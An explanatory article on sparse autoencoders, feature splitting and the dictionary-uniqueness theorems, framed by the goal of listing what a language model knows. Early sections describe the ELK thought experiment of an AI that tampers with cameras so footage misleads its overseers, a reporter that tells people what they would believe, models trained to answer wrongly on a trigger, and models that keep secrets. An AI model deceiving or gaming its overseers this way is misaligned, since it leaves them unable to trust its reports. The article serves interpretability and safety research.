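# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, and whether they can give a unique list of the facts a language model represents

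## Sparse autoencoders and the hope of listing what a model knows

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to separate that activity into parts a person can interpret. The SAE learns a large dictionary of these parts, and only a few entries are active on any given word. Many researchers hoped that such a dictionary would be a complete list of what the language model represents. A well-known difficulty is feature splitting, in which one broad entry in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower entries in a larger dictionary for the same model. Whether a single correct list exists matters most when people cannot rely on the model's outputs to learn what it has inferred.

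### Latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a case in a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure then looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to human judges. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. To predict the footage correctly when the camera has been tampered with, the predictor must represent somewhere in its computation that the camera no longer shows the room. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, and they call the problem of getting a system to report it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

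The obvious remedy is to give the predictor a second output, a "reporter" that answers questions, and to train it on questions whose answers people can be sure of. But two different reporters would do equally well in that training. One translates the predictor's internal state into human terms, while the other, the "human simulator", outputs what a person watching the footage would conclude. They disagree only where the footage would mislead a person, and there are no trustworthy answers to train on for those cases.

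Real language models can show a similar gap between what they represent and what they output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read one chosen property from a model's internal numbers. The probes usually recovered the correct answer even where the model's output was wrong, especially in the middle layers. This is fairly direct evidence for latent knowledge, although the researchers created the gap deliberately. A probe also needs labelled examples of the property it detects, so somebody has to think of that property first, and the worry in the vault example is tampering that nobody has thought of.

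It is less clear what "knows" means here. One proposal is that a model knows a fact if that fact figures in the best explanation of the model's predictions. The Alignment Research Center, which published the ELK report, develops a working version of this idea in *Finding gliders in the game of life*. The game of life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across it. In the example, scientists see only the readings of two sensors, A and B, some distance apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the two were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists observe this on 0.01%. They train a model to predict the readings, and it reproduces this higher rate.

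Suppose the model internally simulates the whole grid. An explanation of its predictions that treats every cell as independent of its neighbours predicts no surplus. A better explanation adds that sometimes five cells happen to form a glider, nothing blocks its path, and it crosses A and then B. Even a crude calculation on this basis gives a rate of about 0.004%, which is below the observed figure but forty times what coincidence would produce. The explanation of the model's predictions now includes the glider, although the training data contained only sensor readings and the scientists may have no idea what a glider looks like.

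The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the same reasoning to the vault. The method is to find the normal reason why the diamond keeps appearing on camera, using situations known to be free of tampering, and then to check on a new input whether that reason still holds or something else is producing the picture. The Alignment Research Center concedes that there is not yet an adequate notion of "explanation" for this purpose. The "best" explanation is also hard to define. Gliders might explain 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors while some rarer pattern explains the rest. The Alignment Research Center at first hoped that the simplest argument covering most of the effect would single out the gliders, but it came to think that this does not always work and moved to a different approach. If two equally good explanations of a model's predictions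 mentioned different things, the definition would give two accounts of what the model knows.

In practice, a language model is also harder to explain than the glider example. Anyone who looks inside the glider model finds a grid of cells and can explain its behavior in terms of them. Inside a language model they find only long lists of numbers, so they need meaningful parts before they can explain its predictions. SAEs are one attempt to provide those parts.

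### Activations and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model still common in this research, each activation has 768 entries.

A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity, so individual neurons and entries generally do not stand for one thing each. Much interpretability research therefore starts from the linear representation hypothesis, according to which an activation is a sum of a few concept directions, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. A direction is a pattern across all 768 entries, so a concept does not need its own neuron.

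The number of concepts can then exceed the number of neurons. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, language models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which causes some interference, but it stays tolerable because few concepts are present at once.

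SAEs start from the linear picture, though it may not always hold. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) cites work by Engels and colleagues on a group of GPT-2 latents. The activations these latents reconstruct for the names of weekdays form a cycle, which no single direction can capture.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The underlying technique is much older than language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace it to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, the study of how to describe signals using a few elements from a large set. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain the intuition that a body of text may span many concepts, while a single sentence contains very few. A good description of a sentence should therefore use only a few concepts from a long list.

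An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one non-negative number for each dictionary entry, which together form the vector f. The decoder uses those numbers to build x̂, an approximation of the original activation:

f = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and e and d are learned offsets, or biases. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. A latent is active on an input when its number in f is above zero. An active latent contributes that number times its column of D, which is called its decoder direction. The number of latents, called the dictionary size or width, can be far larger than the length of the activation. The GPT-2 dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* range from 768 to 98,304 latents.

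Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the values of all m latents, so every active latent increases the loss. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. With a high λ, the SAE uses fewer latents but has a larger reconstruction error. The standard method also fixes the length of every decoder direction at one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing x̂ by shrinking the numbers in f and lengthening the directions to compensate.

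A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and enforces sparsity directly. Its encoder keeps the k largest values and sets all others to zero, so k fixes the number of active latents (L0). In a ReLU SAE, L0 varies from input to input and depends only indirectly on λ.

As a toy example, suppose activations have three entries and the dictionary has four latents. Suppose also that each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction and all biases are zero. The activation for a question about France is (2, 0.1, 3). The labels are invented.

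| Latent | Label | Decoder direction | Encoder value | Value after TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | France | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Legal text | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | Question | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | French law | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.28 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2 × (1, 0, 0) and 3 × (0, 0, 1) to get (2, 0, 3). The squared error is 0.1², or 0.01. Two latents reconstruct the activation almost perfectly, and we can read the result as "a question, about France".

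A ReLU SAE with the same weights would leave all four latents active, and latent 4 would distort the reconstruction. Training can prevent this through the biases. An offset of −0.1 on latent 2 and −1.3 on latent 4 brings both to zero or below, and ReLU sets them to zero. With λ at 0.2, the loss is then 0.01 plus 0.2 × 5, or 1.01. If latent 2 were active at 0.1, the error would vanish but the penalty would rise to 1.02, so the sparser description has a slightly lower loss. Lowering latent 1 from 2 to 1.9 also adds 0.01 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.02. An L1 penalty therefore tends to make activations too small for how strongly each concept is present, an effect TopK does not have.

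The loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, and has no term for meaning. Researchers expect the resulting latents to match concepts because they assume that the model's activations are sparse sums of concept directions.

### How a latent gets its label

After training, a latent is a direction and a rule for when it is active. To find out what it might represent, researchers look at the texts where its value is highest. In one example that Peng and colleagues reproduce from a general text corpus, a latent's top texts include English passages on Byzantine art and on Constantinople, a French passage about "l'empire d'Orient" and a Spanish one about the eastern Roman emperor. "Byzantine Empire" is an easy label to agree on, and the spread of languages suggests that the latent responds to a subject rather than a particular string of letters.

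Large dictionaries have too many latents for people to label by hand, so a second language model usually does it. Paulo and Belrose (2026) used a typical procedure in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using eight billion tokens of text. For each latent, they showed a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 examples drawn from the whole range of the latent's values and had it write a short explanation. They then gave the larger model the explanation and 200 sequences, and had it identify which 100 the latent was active on. The detection score is the share of sequences it classified correctly. A related score, called fuzzing, measures how well the model can tell whether the latent is active on one highlighted token.

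The explanations averaged 0.72 on the detection test, where guessing would score 0.5. A quarter scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Some explanations fit very well, such as "adverbs that express frequency" ("often", "sometimes"), which scored 0.94, but the typical explanation fits its latent only loosely. Even a high score shows only that the explanation predicts when the latent is active, not that the language model uses the latent's direction for anything.

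Paulo and Belrose distinguish "latent" from "feature" for this reason. They use "latent" for the weights in the SAE and "feature" for the concept that a latent may represent. The latent belongs to the SAE, but that leaves open whether the feature belongs to the language model. It also leaves open whether a feature such as "Byzantine Empire", which names a topic, can express a fact.

### The hope of a complete list

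If latents correspond to features of the model, a large enough SAE might find them all. Paulo and Belrose quote Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 described the goal as being to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". They also quote Chris Olah, a founder of this line of research, who connected this goal to safety in 2023. With a full list of features, researchers might be able to check properties of the form "a model will never lie".

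A claim of that kind would need a complete list of features. Testing outputs cannot settle it, because "never" covers inputs that no one has tried. An investigator with a complete list could look for every feature connected with deception and check when each becomes active. If the list were partial, an investigator who found nothing suspicious could not tell whether there was nothing to find or the relevant feature was missing.

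A list would also avoid the main limitation of probes, which is that the researcher must specify the question beforehand. Peng and colleagues make this their main argument for SAEs, which they consider most useful for discovering concepts that the researcher could not have named in advance. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, a study of models that keep secrets, includes SAEs among its tools on the premise that a model must represent a secret internally to act on it. If that is right and the SAE's dictionary is complete, the dictionary should contain the secret.

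These hopes appear to presuppose that a network has one objective decomposition into features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives the presupposition a more exact form. It calls a set of units canonical if the set is:

- unique, so that there are no rival versions of it;
- complete, so that it includes all the necessary features;
- atomic, so that no unit divides into smaller ones.

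Uniqueness here ignores trivial differences such as the order of the latents, because reordering them doesn't change what the SAE computes. Each condition matters for listing what a model knows. If the set is not unique, two investigators could examine the same model and produce different lists without either making a mistake. If the set is incomplete, the model may still represent something that is missing from the list. If the units are not atomic, one entry may combine several things the model represents separately, as "French law" does in the toy dictionary above.

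Bricken and colleagues, whose 2023 work helped establish the method for language models, conjectured that SAEs might identify a set of "true features" if the dictionary was large enough. On that view, a small dictionary approximates these features coarsely, and training a larger one would fix the problem.

The same researchers also reported feature splitting. In one SAE they found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it. One was active on letters in base64 text, one on digits, and one on stretches that encode ASCII, the standard code for plain English characters. All four labels make sense. It is not obvious that the three narrow latents describe what the model represents more accurately than the broad one, and a still larger dictionary might divide them again. If two dictionaries both reconstruct a model's activations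 well but have different entries, it is unclear which of them lists what the model represents.

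## Theorems on when a sparse dictionary is unique

Researchers faced this question with photographs long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Various algorithms fitted sparse dictionaries to small patches from different collections of natural images and found similar entries, short striped patterns called Gabor functions. This suggested that the entries reflected structure in the images rather than the choice of algorithm. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) cites such findings as a reason to ask when data determine their dictionary.

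A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the method determine it uniquely. Identifiability theorems assume that the data are sparse sums of elements from some true dictionary, and prove that any dictionary meeting certain conditions must be the true one. Their relevance to SAEs depends on those conditions.

### When data fix a dictionary

Each data point has the form y = Aa, where the columns of A are the directions in the true dictionary and a is a code, a list of how strongly each direction is present. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its numbers are nonzero. Uniqueness again means uniqueness up to order, and here also up to scale, because doubling a direction and halving its number in every code leaves the data unchanged.

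The true dictionary A must also give different data points for different k-sparse codes, so if Aa₁ = Aa₂ and both codes are k-sparse, then a₁ = a₂. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, call this the spark condition. It holds exactly when no set of 2k directions in the dictionary contains one that is a weighted sum of the others.

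The toy dictionary from the previous section fails this test for k = 2. Its "French law" direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), equals 0.6 times "France" plus 0.8 times "Legal text". The activation (0.6, 1.8, 0) can therefore be written exactly with two latents in two different ways, as 0.6 of "France" plus 1.8 of "Legal text" or as 1 of "French law" plus 1 of "Legal text".

If A does satisfy the spark condition, the data determine it, and the reason is easiest to see when k = 1. Each data point is then a multiple of one dictionary entry, so the points lie on m separate lines through the origin, one for each entry. Any other dictionary with m entries that also uses one entry per point must have an entry along each of these lines. That accounts for all m of its entries, so it is the same dictionary.

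With k = 2, the points that use entries 1 and 2 lie in a plane. A rival dictionary has finitely many pairs of entries, so if the plane contains enough points, some pair must account for at least two that point in different directions. That pair then spans the same plane. The same holds for the plane of entries 1 and 3. The two planes meet in one line, the direction of entry 1, so the rival dictionary must contain that direction too. This argument works only because entry 1 appears with different entries. If entries 1 and 2 appeared only with each other, the data would determine their plane but not the two directions inside it.

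In *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) proved a general uniqueness theorem. It requires every combination of k dictionary entries to occur in at least k + 1 data points, and it also places conditions on any alternative dictionary, including the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer removed the conditions on the alternative. In their theorem, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly with k-sparse codes must be the original.

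Both results assume a great deal of data. With four entries taken two at a time, there are six combinations, and 18 random samples are enough, three for each combination. With 512 entries taken 32 at a time, which is small for an SAE, there are about 7 × 10⁵⁰ combinations, and the same theorem needs 33 samples for each, or about 2 × 10⁵² in total. Paulo and Belrose used eight billion tokens. Far fewer samples than the theorems require may be enough, since Hillar and Sommer report that computer experiments succeed with less data.

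Garfinkle and Hillar relaxed several of the conditions. They allowed for noise, showing that if another dictionary reproduces every point to within a small error, its directions differ from the true ones by at most a constant times that error. They also showed that the data need not contain most combinations of entries. For example, if 10,000 dictionary entries are laid out in a 100 by 100 grid and k = 100, the data need only contain the 200 combinations formed by whole rows and columns, because each entry is the only one that its row and column share. The worst-case guarantee still requires a huge number of samples of each combination, but in their simulations of small cases, a small fraction of that number was nearly always enough.

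The result also covers learned dictionaries that are larger than the true one, which matters because nobody knows the true size for a language model. In the grid example, a learned dictionary of 12,000 entries that reproduces the data must contain at least 8,000 of the 10,000 true ones. At 20,000 entries, the result no longer guarantees that the dictionary contains any of them.

These theorems apply to any dictionary that reproduces the data, however someone obtained it. They do not show that training will find the dictionary. Checking the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large dictionaries in general.

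A correct dictionary can also look meaningless. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed image patches of 16 by 16 pixels to half as many numbers. The dictionary learned from the compressed data looked like noise, but correlating its codes with the original patches recovered the familiar striped patterns, which showed that the codes were correct.

### The restricted isometry property

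The spark condition only separates codes that produce exactly the same activation. SAEs reconstruct activations with some error, so they need a margin of safety, and the restricted isometry property supplies one. A dictionary D with directions of length one has this property at level δ if, for every k-sparse code z,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here ‖z‖ is the length of z. An isometry is a map that preserves lengths, and this one preserves them approximately, for sparse codes only. This means the directions in any small group are nearly perpendicular to each other. If δ is zero, the directions in every group of k are exactly perpendicular.

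"Legal text" and "French law" in the toy dictionary have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A code with 1 on "Legal text" and −1 on "French law" has squared length 2, but it produces the vector (−0.6, 0.2, 0), whose squared length is 0.4. The ratio of the squared lengths is 0.2, so δ must be at least 0.8. A code that also uses "France", with 0.6 on "France", 0.8 on "Legal text" and −1 on "French law", produces the zero vector, which no δ below 1 allows.

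If two k-sparse codes give nearly the same activation, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and D maps it almost to zero. If the lower bound in the inequality holds for all 2k-sparse vectors, that difference must be small, so the two codes are nearly identical. The bound must cover vectors with negative entries because the difference between two SAE codes can have them, even though the codes themselves do not.

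This property is compatible with superposition. Random directions have it with high probability once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times k log(m/k). Because of the logarithm, a much larger dictionary needs only moderately more dimensions.

### Atoms and the cost of a smaller dictionary

The classical theorems compare dictionaries with the same m and the same k, whereas SAEs differ in both. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask what happens when size and sparsity can vary. They turn the linear representation hypothesis into a postulate: for every input x, the model's representation is

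f(x) = Az(x)

where A has M directions and z(x) is a code of non-negative numbers, at most K of them above zero. They also require ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every 2K-sparse v, with γ a fixed positive constant. This is the lower half of restricted isometry. They call the entries of this dictionary atoms.

Suppose a second dictionary with m latents, at most k of them active at once, also reproduces every f(x) exactly. By Theorem 1, k is at least K. If m = M and k = K, the second dictionary is the atomic dictionary, possibly in a different order. If m < M, k must be at least 2K. For example, if M = 100,000 and K = 32, a dictionary with 99,999 latents would need at least 64 of them active on some input.

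The proof that a smaller rival needs so many latents starts by linking each atom to the rival latents that rebuild it. Any K atoms appear together in some inputs, and the rival describes each of those inputs with k latents, so any K atoms link to at most k latents in total. Any group of up to 2K atoms is also linearly independent, so rebuilding it takes at least as many latents as it has atoms. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that when k is below 2K, these two facts allow each atom to be paired with a different latent. The rival then has at least M latents, so it is not smaller.

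In their informal example, someone looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. With a tiny vocabulary, this person might coin the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word in the dictionary and another in each description. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary then has two words, the same as if they had used "tree" and "sidewalk", and a lone tree takes two words to describe instead of one.

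"Sidewalktree" is a bad word only because trees sometimes appear without sidewalks. If they never did, the single word would be more concise, and nothing in the data would favour splitting it. Theorem 1 excludes such cases with a condition called richness. For every choice of K atoms, there must be inputs that use only those atoms, in proportions so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all these inputs.

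This is a very strong condition. With K = 32, some texts would have to combine Byzantine history, trigonometry and potato recipes with 29 other unrelated subjects, and other texts would have to combine every other selection of 32 subjects. A finite set of texts cannot literally satisfy this condition, because each text supplies only one point and a finite number of lines through the origin would cover them all. The condition describes an idealised model that accepts any mixture of ideas in any proportions.

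The theorem also requires rival dictionaries to satisfy the lower isometry bound themselves, which excludes a dictionary containing "France", "Legal text" and an exact blend of the two. The standard SAE loss has no term that enforces this bound, so a trained SAE may well not meet the theorem's conditions.

### Dictionaries with too few entries

Theorem 1 also assumes perfect reconstruction, which SAEs do not achieve on real activations. Theorem 2, which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg call the recovery principle, covers a more realistic case, in which the dictionary has fewer latents than there are atoms and reconstructs activations only approximately.

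Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active on an input from the training data. Rank the atoms from most to least common, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms after the m-th. A dictionary of m latents recovers atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where the constant C does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent's decoder direction lies close to the atom, and that some latent is active on nearly the same inputs. As m grows, T(m) shrinks. Larger dictionaries therefore recover a longer run of the most common atoms, including those that smaller dictionaries had already recovered.

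The proof compares the SAE with a dictionary that keeps the m most common atoms and drops the rest. That dictionary's error is at most a constant times T(m). If the SAE's error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it is also at most a constant times T(m), so the SAE must reconstruct combinations of common atoms very accurately. Where the error is small enough, a single set of K latents must span nearly the same space as the K atoms. Intersecting these spaces then isolates the individual atoms, much as intersecting planes did in the classical argument.

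This depends on assumptions about both the data and the training. Whenever one atom is active, every other atom must have at least some fixed probability of being absent, so "tree" and "sidewalk" must each sometimes be active without the other. Each input must activate exactly K atoms, with strengths that vary across the full range from 0 to 1. The SAE must also use the correct sparsity, k = K, although nobody knows K for a real language model. Simulations in the paper suggest that the result tolerates some error in k.

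The requirement of near-optimal training is harder to judge. In the theorem, the best possible error is the lowest that any encoder could reach with a dictionary of that size. A standard SAE's encoder has only one layer of weights, so its error may be well above that minimum even if training goes perfectly. Nobody has proved that SAE training reaches the required level.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers few atoms. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the number of atoms covered is proportional to m^(1 − 1/α). With α = 2, that is at most the square root of m, which is a smaller share of a larger dictionary: 64 atoms (about 1.6%) for an SAE with 4,096 latents, and 362 (about 0.3%) for one with 131,072.

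These figures are also calculated with C = 1. The proof constructs C in K steps, each of which makes it much larger, and for K = 32 it exceeds 10²⁹⁰⁰. With a C that large, the inequality would hold for no atom in any undersized dictionary that someone could train. A sharper proof might give a far smaller C. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg call their guarantees "fairly weak", and in their simulations SAEs recovered a much larger fraction of the atoms. Theorem 2 is more useful as a reason to expect a pattern across dictionary sizes than as a way to count recovered features.

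### General features and their special cases

Many concepts break the rule that, for any two atoms, each must sometimes be active without the other. For example, "dog" is never active without "animal". Theorem 3 extends the recovery principle to such cases. It applies to families of three atoms, a parent and two children, and assumes that whenever a family is active, the parent and exactly one child are active. Each child must be the active one with at least some fixed probability. The condition for recovery has the same form as before, but T is computed over families and evaluated at m/3, rounded down, because each family needs three latents.

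Under these assumptions, a large enough dictionary has one latent that is active whenever the parent is, and another for each child. A broad feature that disappears when a dictionary grows should therefore return in a still larger one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg attribute the temporary loss to "molecules", latents that blend several atoms. The theorem does not cover a parent that sometimes appears without either child, as in a text about animals that names no species.

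Theorem 3 guarantees only when the latents are active, and leaves their directions open. Suppose an activation is 2 × animal + 1 × dog, where each word stands for a direction. The same activation is

2.5 × animal + 1 × (dog − 0.5 × animal)

Any non-negative number can replace 0.5 if the first coefficient changes to match. The same latents are active on the same inputs in both descriptions, but the "dog" latent points in a different direction in each. Two SAEs could therefore have "dog" latents that activate on exactly the same texts but look different to a researcher who compares only their decoder directions.

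Peng, Kleinberg and Garg proved restricted versions of their theorems, then used AI to prove the final versions. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, verified the results. The conclusions therefore follow from the assumptions, but Lean cannot check whether a language model satisfies those assumptions.

### One dictionary, different active latents

Even if two SAEs learned the same dictionary, they might activate different latents on the same input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves in Theorem 3.2 that this can happen for some dictionaries even when the two encoders are equally accurate.

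They construct such a dictionary from k perpendicular directions and place every other entry in the space those directions span. Two of the extra entries are tilted versions of the last two perpendicular directions. Any vector this dictionary can produce then has two exact descriptions, each using at most k latents. One uses the perpendicular directions, and the other replaces the last two with the tilted pair. If the two replaced directions contribute to at least one reconstruction, then for any SAE encoder there is another with the same error bound that activates different latents on some input. The two readings of the toy activation (0.6, 1.8, 0) are a small example of this.

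The dictionary in this proof is highly artificial. With k = 40, all of its latents would lie within 40 dimensions, while the activations of Pythia 160M have 768. The alternative encoder may also need negative values, which ReLU SAEs do not allow. The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often it happens in trained SAEs. It is consistent with Theorem 1 of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, because this kind of dictionary violates restricted isometry. But it does show that an investigator who wants to know what a model represents on a particular input needs the active latents to be stable, as well as the dictionary.

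Restricted isometry would rule out the problem, but checking it requires examining every combination of latents. Nelson and colleagues therefore propose an approximate version that considers only combinations that occur in the data. For practically all pairs of randomly chosen inputs, the isometry inequality must hold for every code that uses only latents active on at least one of the two inputs.

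A related quantity, which takes little compute, is the sum of a latent's squared cosine similarities with the others in a pool, averaged over the pool. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, and 0.64 for a pool of just "legal text" and "French law". For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, its expected value is about 0.10. Nelson and colleagues measured 0.183 in a standard TopK SAE on Pythia 160M, using the 80 latents with the largest encoder values on each input. So the candidates for describing an activation overlap more than random directions would. Because this figure is an average, it can be low even if a few groups of latents overlap heavily.

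Theorem 3.6 is a positive result that uses the approximate condition. It applies to two SAEs that both satisfy the condition and have the same number of latents and the same k. It assumes that for every latent, some pair of observed combinations has only that latent in common, and that the values within each combination vary enough. If both SAEs reconstruct every activation accurately, their dictionaries and codes agree approximately, up to order and sign. The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

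Current SAEs are far from accurate enough for this theorem to apply. At k = 40, it requires an error below about 0.7% of the activation's length on every input, even if all other constants are as favourable as possible. The standard TopK SAE on Pythia 160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length one, which corresponds to a typical error of about 41%. Nelson and colleagues use the theory to guide a redesigned SAE, whose stability has to be tested experimentally.

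After a conference had accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues translated its proofs into Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra and found that one of this theorem's assumptions was too weak. The proof needs a varied batch of inputs that all activate the same set of latents in the first SAE and also all activate the same set in the second, but the original assumption guaranteed variety only among inputs that share a set in the first. The researchers fixed the proof by strengthening the assumption. Lean has checked the main argument in a version without probabilities, but the step that derives the varied batch from the new assumption has only a conventional written proof.

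### Uniqueness is not evidence of atoms

All these results show that the dictionary is unique only on the condition that a model's activations are sparse sums from a well-behaved dictionary and the other assumptions hold. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg state that Theorem 1 does not prove that atoms exist. They add that its conclusion is so strong that one might even count it against the linear representation hypothesis, given how much SAEs vary in practice. But this variation alone does not refute the hypothesis, because the SAEs might be too small, use the wrong k or be poorly trained. The theorems give no way to tell which assumption has failed.

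A large enough dictionary can reconstruct any set of activations perfectly without revealing anything about how the model works. For example, it could have a separate entry for every activation in the data, and each reconstruction would then need only one active latent.

A dictionary can also be small and accurate without being unique. Suppose that a model represents the time of day as a position on a circle, with all positions equally common. Three directions in the plane of the circle, 120 degrees apart, can reproduce every point exactly with at most two active latents. Rotating all three by, say, ten degrees gives a different dictionary that works just as well but has different boundaries between its features. More data would not help to choose between them. None of the three directions is a unit of what the model represents, which is the position on the circle.

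Support for the hypothesis therefore has to come from trained dictionaries. The recovery principle implies that many of the features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one trained on the same data, and this prediction can be tested.

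## Why features split: derivations and artificial data

Splitting a broad latent into several narrow ones can lower an SAE's training loss even when there is no finer structure to find, so a split does not by itself show that the larger dictionary has found finer structure in the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this by Makelov and colleagues. The test used artificial activations scattered at random around two centres in a 100-dimensional space, so there were only two features to recover. Yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two, for every penalty weight up to about 7.

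Splitting on its own is therefore weak evidence about what a language model represents. Simple cases show what the loss rewards.

### Combinations of independent properties

Suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them on every input. It can also have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one. An SAE trained to use few latents per input will tend to learn the nine if it has room for them. Using one latent for a combination of independent properties is called feature composition.

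Ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes make 30 separate properties but 1,000 combinations, so representing every combination takes far more latents. A small SAE has to represent the properties separately, while a larger one has room for some of the combinations. The small SAE's "blue" latent then appears to split into "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" in the larger one.

The L1 penalty is lower when one latent encodes a combination of features, even though it doesn't count active latents directly. Suppose the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and have length one, and the activation for a blue square is their sum. Two separate latents would each have the value 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A combined latent's direction must also have length one, so it is (blue + square)/√2, and a value of √2 reconstructs the activation exactly. The penalty falls to about 1.41λ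 with no change in the error. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, credits Demian Till with the general argument that an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features rather than the features themselves. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but replacing two active latents with a combined one still frees one of its k active latents for something else.

The saving depends on the two properties having similar strengths. If blue has strength 1.5 and square has strength 0.5, the combined latent can at best reconstruct each with strength 1, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. The separate latents then have the lower loss unless λ is very large. But a larger dictionary could add a latent for blue squares in which blue is the stronger property, and more latents for other proportions.

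Very small SAEs do learn combined directions in training. On artificial inputs that always contained one property from each of two pairs, most of the SAEs learned combined directions, even when the strengths of the two properties varied independently. When three quarters of the inputs contained only one property, more of the SAEs learned the separate directions, though not all did. It is debatable whether a combined latent is always an error. If two properties never appeared apart and always had the same strength, "blue square" would be as good a description as any, as with "sidewalktree".

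### Features that imply other features

Colour and shape vary independently, but some features imply others. A text about a dog, for example, is always also about an animal. When one feature implies another, the same saving can lead to feature absorption, in which a general latent doesn't activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent covers them instead. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) named the effect, measured it by testing whether latents detect a word's first letter, and attributed it to the pressure for sparsity when features occur together.

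Shi and colleagues derive a case in which absorption lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Let "animal" and "dog" be perpendicular directions of length one. A text about a dog has the activation animal + dog, and a text about some other animal has the activation animal. Start with one latent for each direction. Then move a share δ of the animal direction into the dog latent, so that the dog latent points along dog + δ × animal, and have the animal latent's encoder subtract the same share when dog is present. On a dog text, the animal latent now contributes (1 − δ) × animal and the dog latent contributes dog + δ × animal, which still add up to animal + dog.

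The table gives the latents' values on a dog text, with every decoder direction scaled to length one as in the standard method.

| Share moved (δ) | Value of "animal" latent | Value of "dog" latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

At δ = 1, the animal latent is inactive on every dog text but still active on texts about cats and horses, so its top texts would support the label "animal". An investigator who used it to find every text about animals would miss the ones about dogs. The derivation proves that the dictionary with the original two directions is not the best, since others in the family reconstruct just as well at a lower penalty. It does not prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs, because it covers only one family of dictionaries.

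Dorrell derives a more general result about which dictionaries are locally optimal, meaning that no small change lowers the loss. The analysis uses an idealised L1 SAE, in which every input gets the best possible latent values rather than those a one-layer encoder computes. If one latent is active only when another is, the pair can be locally optimal only if their directions coincide.

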